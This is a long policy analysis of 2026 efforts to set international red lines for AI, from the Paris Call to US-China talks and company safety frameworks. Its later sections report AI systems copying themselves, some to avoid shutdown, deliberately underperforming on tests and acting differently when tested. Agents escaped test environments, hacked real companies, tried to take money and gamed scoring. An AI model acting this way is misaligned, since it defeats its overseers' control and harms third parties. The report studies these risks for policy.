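Mass surveillance is missing from the workshop list, although the organisers say all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against it in 2021. The organisers do not explain the omission. Governments may find it easier to accept a ban on surveillance in a recommendation than in an agreement that inspectors might enforce.

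### Can rivals agree on a minimum?

The organisers' best argument is that red lines require very little of governments. Governments that disagree about privacy, free speech or industrial policy may still share an interest in preventing an engineered pandemic, so the least they could agree on is a short list of catastrophes to prevent. The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention went further, and its inspectorate has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

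These precedents show that enemies can agree on a ban, but they give less reason to expect those in the lead to accept limits on themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons and mostly restricted countries that had none, whereas an AI red line on capabilities would restrict the leading developers first.

The organisers say that if the great powers refuse, middle-sized countries and campaigners could produce a treaty without them, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear weapons ban of 2017. But a country that joins the mine ban can clear its own fields whatever the United States does, while it can do little about an AI model that an American or Chinese company trains at home, except refuse to buy it. A treaty among middle powers would therefore have to work by restricting access to their markets, and it would need enough members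 to make exclusion expensive for those companies.

Critics can also object that a call without definitions commits its signatories to very little. A person who fears killer robots and a person who fears election propaganda can both sign, then disagree about the treaty. Governments have the same problem, which Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses in Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The interview's introduction notes that perceptions of AI risk differ sharply between the developed and developing worlds. The organisers reply that experts and diplomats should write the definitions. This is reasonable, and a detailed list would probably have reduced the number of signatures. But leaving out the definitions meant that nearly all the drafting still had to happen before the deadline.

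A third objection is that governments should enforce the laws they already have. The EU has banned social scoring, and the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The organisers cite both as foundations. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that current rules are mostly national or regional, often voluntary, and rarely written for the most advanced systems. That seems right for self-replication or loss of control, which few laws address. It is less persuasive for child abuse images or social scoring, which governments can act against without a treaty.

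The remaining objection is that the leading AI states have not consented. No argument can settle this objection in advance, and the events of 2026 are the best evidence.

### From Delhi to the Security Council

The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. They held their Delhi workshop during the summit, but they report no such endorsement in their account of the campaign's progress. They also hoped that the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July, would include a list of red lines in its outcome document. In September they were still asking governments to open negotiations, which suggests that it did not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later praised the Geneva meeting for its attendance, saying that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according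 to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Governments answered more clearly on 21 September, one day before the call's first anniversary, when a group led by Finland and Norway published a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. The first 22 signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

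Unlike the scientists, most of these signatories had the authority to bind a state, but they chose not to use it. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

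The statement contains no prohibitions. A red line would require developers to stop, and the signatories did not ask for that. In the last phrase, they even assume that developers will cross the thresholds, and the response would be a meeting. That could still be valuable, since nobody currently has a duty to convene one.

Two days later, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and so within the Council's remit, because it spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, so it could in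 theory create a red line much faster than a treaty conference. But the United States and China each have a veto, and their positions at the briefing were far apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The campaign's organisers published their own response on 24 September with AI Safety Connect, a group that runs AI safety meetings alongside diplomatic events. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomed the Call for Control, which more than 27 heads of state and government had backed by then. The statement also named a specific limit, which the original call had avoided doing. It said governments should restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, "until it can be done safely".

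This demand is more definite than the Global Call but less absolute. The ban would lift once the activity is safe, which makes it a condition on development, and its effect depends on who judges the safety. The organisers recognise this and object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common, independently verified threshold and to give an authority the power to enforce it. They also want auditors to choose the scope of their own tests and publish the results. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. Signing had been open for only a few days, so the small number does not prove that a more specific demand attracts less support, though it would not be surprising if it did.

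### The Paris Call

A meeting held by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the September statement, it was signed by companies as well as governments. The lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. By 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Late signatures presumably explain some of the difference.

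The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reports, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository for them.

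| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | Nobody in law, though companies made commitments of their own |
| What exactly does it ban? | Nothing | Nothing |
| How would anyone see a breach? | Testing before release, independent evaluation and shared incident reports | Disclosure, published test results, whistleblowers and outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
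| Who decides that there was one? | Nobody yet; an institution that states might create could enable verification | National authorities, under whatever standards they set or recognise |
| What follows? | States would meet when a threshold is crossed | Not specified |

The shutdown promise comes closest to one of the ten examples, the ban on developing systems that nobody can terminate. But the developers promised only to shut down operations "within their control". Several of the signatories publish models for anyone to download, and the downloaded copies are outside their control. The Paris text acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from such models, and asks for the risk to be addressed without losing the benefits of open release, but does not say how.

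The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards is similarly weak, because the standards are those that the competent national authorities have established or recognised. A company in a country with undemanding standards can comply without changing anything. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also noted that the French presidency had announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

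CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is accurate, even though CeSIA had spent a year asking for enforceable prohibitions and was bound to find a declaration disappointing. A company could comply with the text while training a model with every ability on the Beijing list, if it described those abilities honestly and installed an off switch.

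In a later video message to a summit in Barbados, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets, which would give the principles some force. The proposal resembles the penalty in the Beijing roadmap, except that it would apply to companies directly. The EU's market is large enough to make such a threat credible, but the principles would need to be much more precise before a regulator could decide that a company had failed to accept them.

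### Bridgetown and the smaller states

The UN and Barbados hosted that summit, the Special Summit on AI Safety, in Bridgetown on 23 November. The hosts wanted principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report that draws on AFP.

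The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they did not ban anything.

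Guterres went a little further, asking UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Even if they met his target, the framework would arrive almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to get it adopted.

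Poorer countries have a practical reason to emphasize capacity. According to Mediafax, a UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A state with no one to test a model cannot verify that the model complies with a treaty, and would have to trust the findings of richer states or AI companies.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and allAfrica quoted her as saying it should be "a condition of the sale". A contract of this kind needs no treaty, and it specifies what the buyer can do after an incident. But it would stop the model's use only in Barbados, so it would not affect an AI agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from a server abroad.

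### The United States and China

The American government objects to others setting rules for AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) At home, the government relies partly on voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord that technology companies signed in September.

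The US government does sometimes restrict AI. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The government can evidently accept limits on AI companies when it imposes them itself, but it is harder to get it to accept limits that other states help set.

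The organisers' account of political support looks optimistic. They list Vice President Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for "binding international guardrails on AI", which is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios told the Security Council. They also include Pope Francis in the same list of developments since the launch, although he died five months before the launch.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In October it published a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). The idea has appeal for states that other forums leave out. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 members had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. But preferring the UN as a venue does not commit China to any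 particular ban. China was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control, and it did not sign the Paris Call.

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a draft resolution about AI governance. The draft, which Russia introduced, endorses the UN as a forum for talks on civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. According to *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, a Russian diplomat presented the result as a win over Western resistance.

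Fewer than half of the 183 countries that took part in the vote supported a text that prohibits nothing. This is weak evidence of what governments thought of the text, since some may have been voting against Russia. Two months earlier, the European Commission's president had signed a statement asking UN members to consider a new international institution. Still, anyone who wants the General Assembly to launch negotiations on red lines would need a sponsor and a wording that attract more support.

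The United States and China have made more progress by talking directly. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement kept the word AI.

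The channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, because neither side now has a clear way to convince the other that such an intrusion was not an attack. However, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. He is restating the second and fourth of the five questions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the same newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

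When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they apparently agreed on something like a red line on use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since the first would cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, while the second might permit an autonomous strike on a single vehicle. He then gave a third version, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, which would leave open what happens after the launch. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since it includes a person who only watches a screen.

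A written text might have settled these points, but VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It therefore falls outside the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty. Unwritten agreements can still have legal force, but a state relying on this one would first have to prove what the two men said. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". He may have meant the same thing as Bessent, or something much more general.

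The two governments scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help provide the evidence that any future red line needs, but it would not create a red line.

### December 2026

By early December, governments had taken neither of the two routes the organisers had laid out for the end of the year. The General Assembly had not welcomed a set of red lines or invited negotiations on them. Willing states had issued a joint statement, the Paris Call, but it did not launch treaty talks.

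As late as 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said at a meeting in Brussels that the EU should initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Estonia's minister wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, such as AI propaganda and autonomous weapons. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update says is meant to build political support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027.

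## Have the proposed lines been crossed? Capability tests and the 2026 incidents

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. No institution was responsible for checking their claim. Researchers and companies have since published much more evidence about replication, AI research, help with weapons and cyberattacks, some of it from real break-ins in 2026. Whether any of this evidence shows that a line has been crossed often depends on how one reads the Beijing text.

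### Replication on a prepared machine

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. Then they told the system to replicate itself on that computer and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

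The researchers needed downloadable models because a system can copy itself fully only if it can access its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's o1 runs on the company's servers, so a "copy" of an agent based on it would stop working when OpenAI turned off the original.

Neither model refused the task in any trial, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to refuse. Llama sometimes failed because it started a dummy program instead of the model, and one trial failed because a system shut down its own model while trying to clear a fault.

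A second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves to a separate virtual machine. Eleven did so at least once in ten trials. The best succeeded seven times, and a model small enough for a mid-range personal computer succeeded three times. Models with higher general ability tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69), so the ability seems to be a by-product of ordinary progress, and a developer could not easily avoid it while continuing to improve its models.

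The main objection is that the researchers made the task easy. They gave each system the login details for a target machine that already had suitable chips and basic software, though the system had to find and install some necessary packages. Nobody tried to stop the copying or remove the copy. A system that escaped in the real world would have to find computing power, buy or steal it, and keep it after someone noticed.

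The Beijing line requires both approval and assistance for copying. The Fudan researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but they gave no help once a trial had begun. Read literally, the systems crossed the line because they could copy themselves without assistance, though supplying the machine and the login was arguably assistance. The Beijing signatories were presumably also worried about systems that nobody could switch off, and the Fudan researchers deleted every copy before the next trial.

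The studies provide less evidence on whether a system would copy itself unasked. In the 2024 example of "shutdown avoidance", a person had to add code that ordered the system to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived. But in 2025 the researchers reported some cases in which a system doing unrelated work found signs of a coming shutdown and copied itself first, without an explicit instruction.

### Survival outside the laboratory

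The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on the component skills of replication. Its tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it and keeping access to it. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass a financial service's identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with installing copies and keeping access, the skills that matter most for survival.

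A regulator can learn more from a model's failure on these tests than from its success. The AI Security Institute reasons that a model that cannot perform all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, while one that can might still be unable to complete them in sequence undetected. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

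Models may also fail tests on purpose, as the Beijing signatories feared. AISI found that they can do so when told to, sometimes subtly enough that automated monitors miss it. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. That is mildly encouraging, but the search would have missed a model that did badly on purpose without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

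More recent tests have included some hacking. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2026 that AI agents had broken into vulnerable test machines, copied a model's weights there and launched working copies, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Anthropic's Opus 4 managed this about 5% of the time in May 2025, and its successor Opus 4.6 managed it 81% of the time. But The Decoder notes that Claude models cannot reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Spreading a model weaker than the agent itself may fall outside the Beijing line, which covers exact copies and new systems of "similar or greater" ability. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought a company with even moderate monitoring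 would be a much harder target.

In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, which often have poor security. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security barriers removed. Anthropic predicted that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the company stressed it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

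Whether the line has been crossed therefore depends on the test. If a treaty counted copying on a prepared machine, models that anyone could download in 2024 would already have crossed it, and no regulator can recall them. If the treaty required survival on the open internet, an evaluator could prove a breach only by releasing a replicating system to see whether anyone could stop it. Testing on a simulated network, with defenders who hunt for the copies, might be a reasonable compromise.

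### AI systems that do AI research

The Beijing requirement of human approval and assistance also applies to self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, distinguishes two stages. In the first, AI R&D automation, developers delegate more and more research to AI systems, but people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the second, recursive self-improvement, the process needs no human intervention.

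AISI compiled figures on the first stage in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the news site Inc. Russia summarised them. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the research. At OpenAI, each researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays per day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. By September the agents' work would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

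These figures don't show that a line has been crossed. Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous process for developing a new model, and people at both companies were still approving the work and assisting with it. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

The figures also measure something different from what the red line restricts. Claude could lead every research task at Anthropic without crossing the line if supervisors still gave real help, and a system might be able to improve itself unaided even if its developer used it for only a tenth of the research. A better test would give a system a fixed amount of computing power, ask it to improve a model with nobody intervening, and compare the result with what a supervised system achieves. If the supervised system did no better, it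 would be hard to describe the supervision as assistance.

Another problem is that much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and much of AISI's data consisted of the companies' internal estimates. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a regulator could learn that a line had been crossed well after it happened.

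AISI told Burnham that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI was highly uncertain about the pace, because shortages of chips or data, or AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, might slow progress. Burnham responded by asking nations to "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but none forbids a company to build a system that can improve itself.

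### Help with weapons

The Beijing line on weapons is crossed if AI systems "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Two kinds of experiment suggest different answers about whether this has happened.

In AISI's study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the result as making success almost five times more likely, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with AI would be about 34%, which is still a large effect.

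A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, or about four people compared with five if the groups were equal in size.

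The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group succeeded. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need more than 600 participants to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. A doubling might well count as substantial, especially if very many people had access to the model. The Beijing line also refers to *designing* weapons, which is arguably closer to writing a protocol than to carrying one out.

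Neither experiment provides much evidence about people who already have training and equipment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not reached its own threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The Beijing line refers to "actors" in general, so on an ordinary reading Anthropic came close to admitting that the model without its safeguards was over the line.

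Anthropic could reply that customers get the model with safeguards, but AISI has found ways around the safeguards in every system it has tested. The effort required varies greatly. When AISI's experts tested two models released six months apart, they took about 40 times as long to bypass the later model's safeguards against biological misuse. A regulator applying the Beijing line would have to decide how hard the safeguards must be to bypass before the protected model counts as a different system from the unprotected one.

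### Break-ins at real companies

The evidence on cyberattacks includes unplanned real-world events. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents. OpenAI had been testing the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, with some safety restrictions switched off. According to Fortune (2026), the models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and further weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

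Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems, in incidents dating back to April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left its test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that the models compromised three organisations and that one model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

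The Beijing line covers only attacks that an AI system can carry out autonomously and that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The attack on Hugging Face was autonomous in that people had set the agents a cyber test but had not chosen that target. The harm condition is harder to satisfy. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* judged that the damage appeared limited, although one model had tried to access money without permission.

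The limited damage doesn't settle whether the line was crossed, because the line restricts an ability, and a system can have that ability without causing much damage. Many companies download software from Hugging Face, so an intruder with different aims could probably have caused much larger losses. But getting into a network and causing serious losses take different skills, and a bank might notice an attempted theft sooner than a small company would notice an intruder.

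Later tests make it harder to argue that models lack the ability. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulation, the network of a fictional company with sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had removed the models' usual safeguards, so the result does not show what would happen at a well-defended bank. Even so, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Of the lines considered here, the evidence of a crossing is probably strongest for the one on cyberattacks.

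Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks from AI (bdnews24, 2026). This seems fair about Anthropic's open internet connection. But the line concerns what a model could do after it got out, and poor engineering explains how it escaped.

### Nobody to give a ruling

Hugging Face had no body it could ask to rule on whether OpenAI's models had crossed a red line. Ordinary computer crime law is also hard to apply to the case, because it mostly punishes people who break in knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

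Companies reacted first. OpenAI and Hugging Face began a joint investigation, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. At the end of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial firms called for defence against AI-enabled hacking to become "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Stronger defence would help potential victims, but this approach puts much of the burden on them.

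In September an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so it was not simply a response to the attack. The Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, so it could examine whether a company had misled customers about its security, but not whether a model had an ability that scientists in Beijing wanted to ban.

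Axios also reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry into OpenAI. MeriTalk described a letter urging the White House to use the findings on the breach to set up a rules-based process for assessing advanced AI. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, European regulators could act against a developer under the Act, but they would be applying its terms rather than the Beijing list.

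Even AISI, which might have been the natural source of expert evidence, needed permission from others to get early access to models. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving it that access until 11 October.

### A duty to contain

On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. The signatories wanted developers to begin by "air-gapping" such models, or keeping them physically separate from outside networks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they also asked developers and testers to adopt "high-assurance containment standards" immediately, without waiting for governments.

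*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the scientists' description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", so they did not attribute everything to the power of the models. They partly agree with LeCun about the cause but disagree with him about how much it matters. The signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

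The Beijing cyberattack line bans an ability, defined by its possible results, while the October letter proposes rules for how people handle models that have this ability.

| | Beijing line on cyberattacks | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | Nobody yet; the duties would fall on organisations that develop or test cyber-capable models |
| What exactly does it ban? | The ability to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | Inadequate containment, and failure to report when containment fails |
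| How would anyone see a breach? | Capability tests, or an actual attack | Checks on test environments, and compulsory reports |
| Who decides that there was one? | Nobody | An international body might, if governments gave it the authority |
| What follows? | Loss of market access for countries with inadequate rules, under the roadmap | An entry in a registry, and eventual publication |

A containment duty is much easier to apply. Before anything goes wrong, an inspector can check whether Anthropic's testing partner has connected the environment to the internet, and nobody has to estimate the losses an attack might have caused. The duty would also have caught the failure in April, when the first break-ins occurred, even if the models had done nothing with their access.

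OpenAI's case is less straightforward. Its models got out through a flaw nobody had known about, so the company might have met a reasonable standard and still released an attacker. Under a ban on outcomes, the developer would still be responsible, and would have a reason to look for dangers the standard had missed. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring containment and making developers pay for any damage if containment fails.

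Containment is also less suited to models in ordinary use. Customers want agents that can read websites and operate software, and an air-gapped agent can do neither. The news site Arab48 reports that the signatories recognised this and proposed common practices for giving models outside access. Those practices would be harder to write than a rule about test laboratories, and they would have to cover users who deliberately use a model to harm someone.

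Toby Walsh, a signatory and AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compared the proposed registry to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations. This makes the proposal more realistic than a single global ban, although the letter gives the body no legal power over any laboratory. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime (2025)* had earlier proposed a national version, in which developers would prepare a security case before deploying a frontier model and report any incident to a government agency.

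Compulsory reporting requires a developer to notice an incident and then admit to it. Reporting raises *p*, the chance of a confirmed finding in the deterrence condition, only if developers lose more by hiding an incident than by disclosing it. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a registry that accepted reports only from developers would have recorded the attack late. The registry would also need to accept reports from victims, including those who don't yet know that the intruder was an AI system.

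## Company safety thresholds and the laws that back them

Companies can adopt limits on their own models without a treaty. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists American signatories such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Zhipu AI was also a signatory, and its chief executive had personally signed the Beijing statement two months earlier.

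Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that lists capability thresholds and the company's response when a model reaches them. The framework had to identify severe risks that the company would consider intolerable unless adequately reduced. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This promise is the closest the companies have jointly come to accepting a red line.

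The main weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold. A company could set one that no model would reach for years and still keep its promise. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that governments agreed in their own Seoul declaration to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would allow all the companies to be held to one standard, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks still contain their own. The companies' commitments also have no legal force. AGORA's database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) classes them as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

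### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns the general promise into a procedure with four steps.

1. **Capability level.** OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. **Evaluation.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts.
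3. **Safeguards.** A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. One at the Critical level also needs them during development.
4. **Decision.** The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The company's board can reverse the decision.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rule at this level is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

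This threshold, like a containment duty, is easier to test than the Beijing line on cyberattacks because it does not depend on financial losses. But OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many". It also treats autonomous replication and deliberately failing tests, two other concerns of the Beijing scientists, only as subjects for research, and has set no level of either at which it would halt development.

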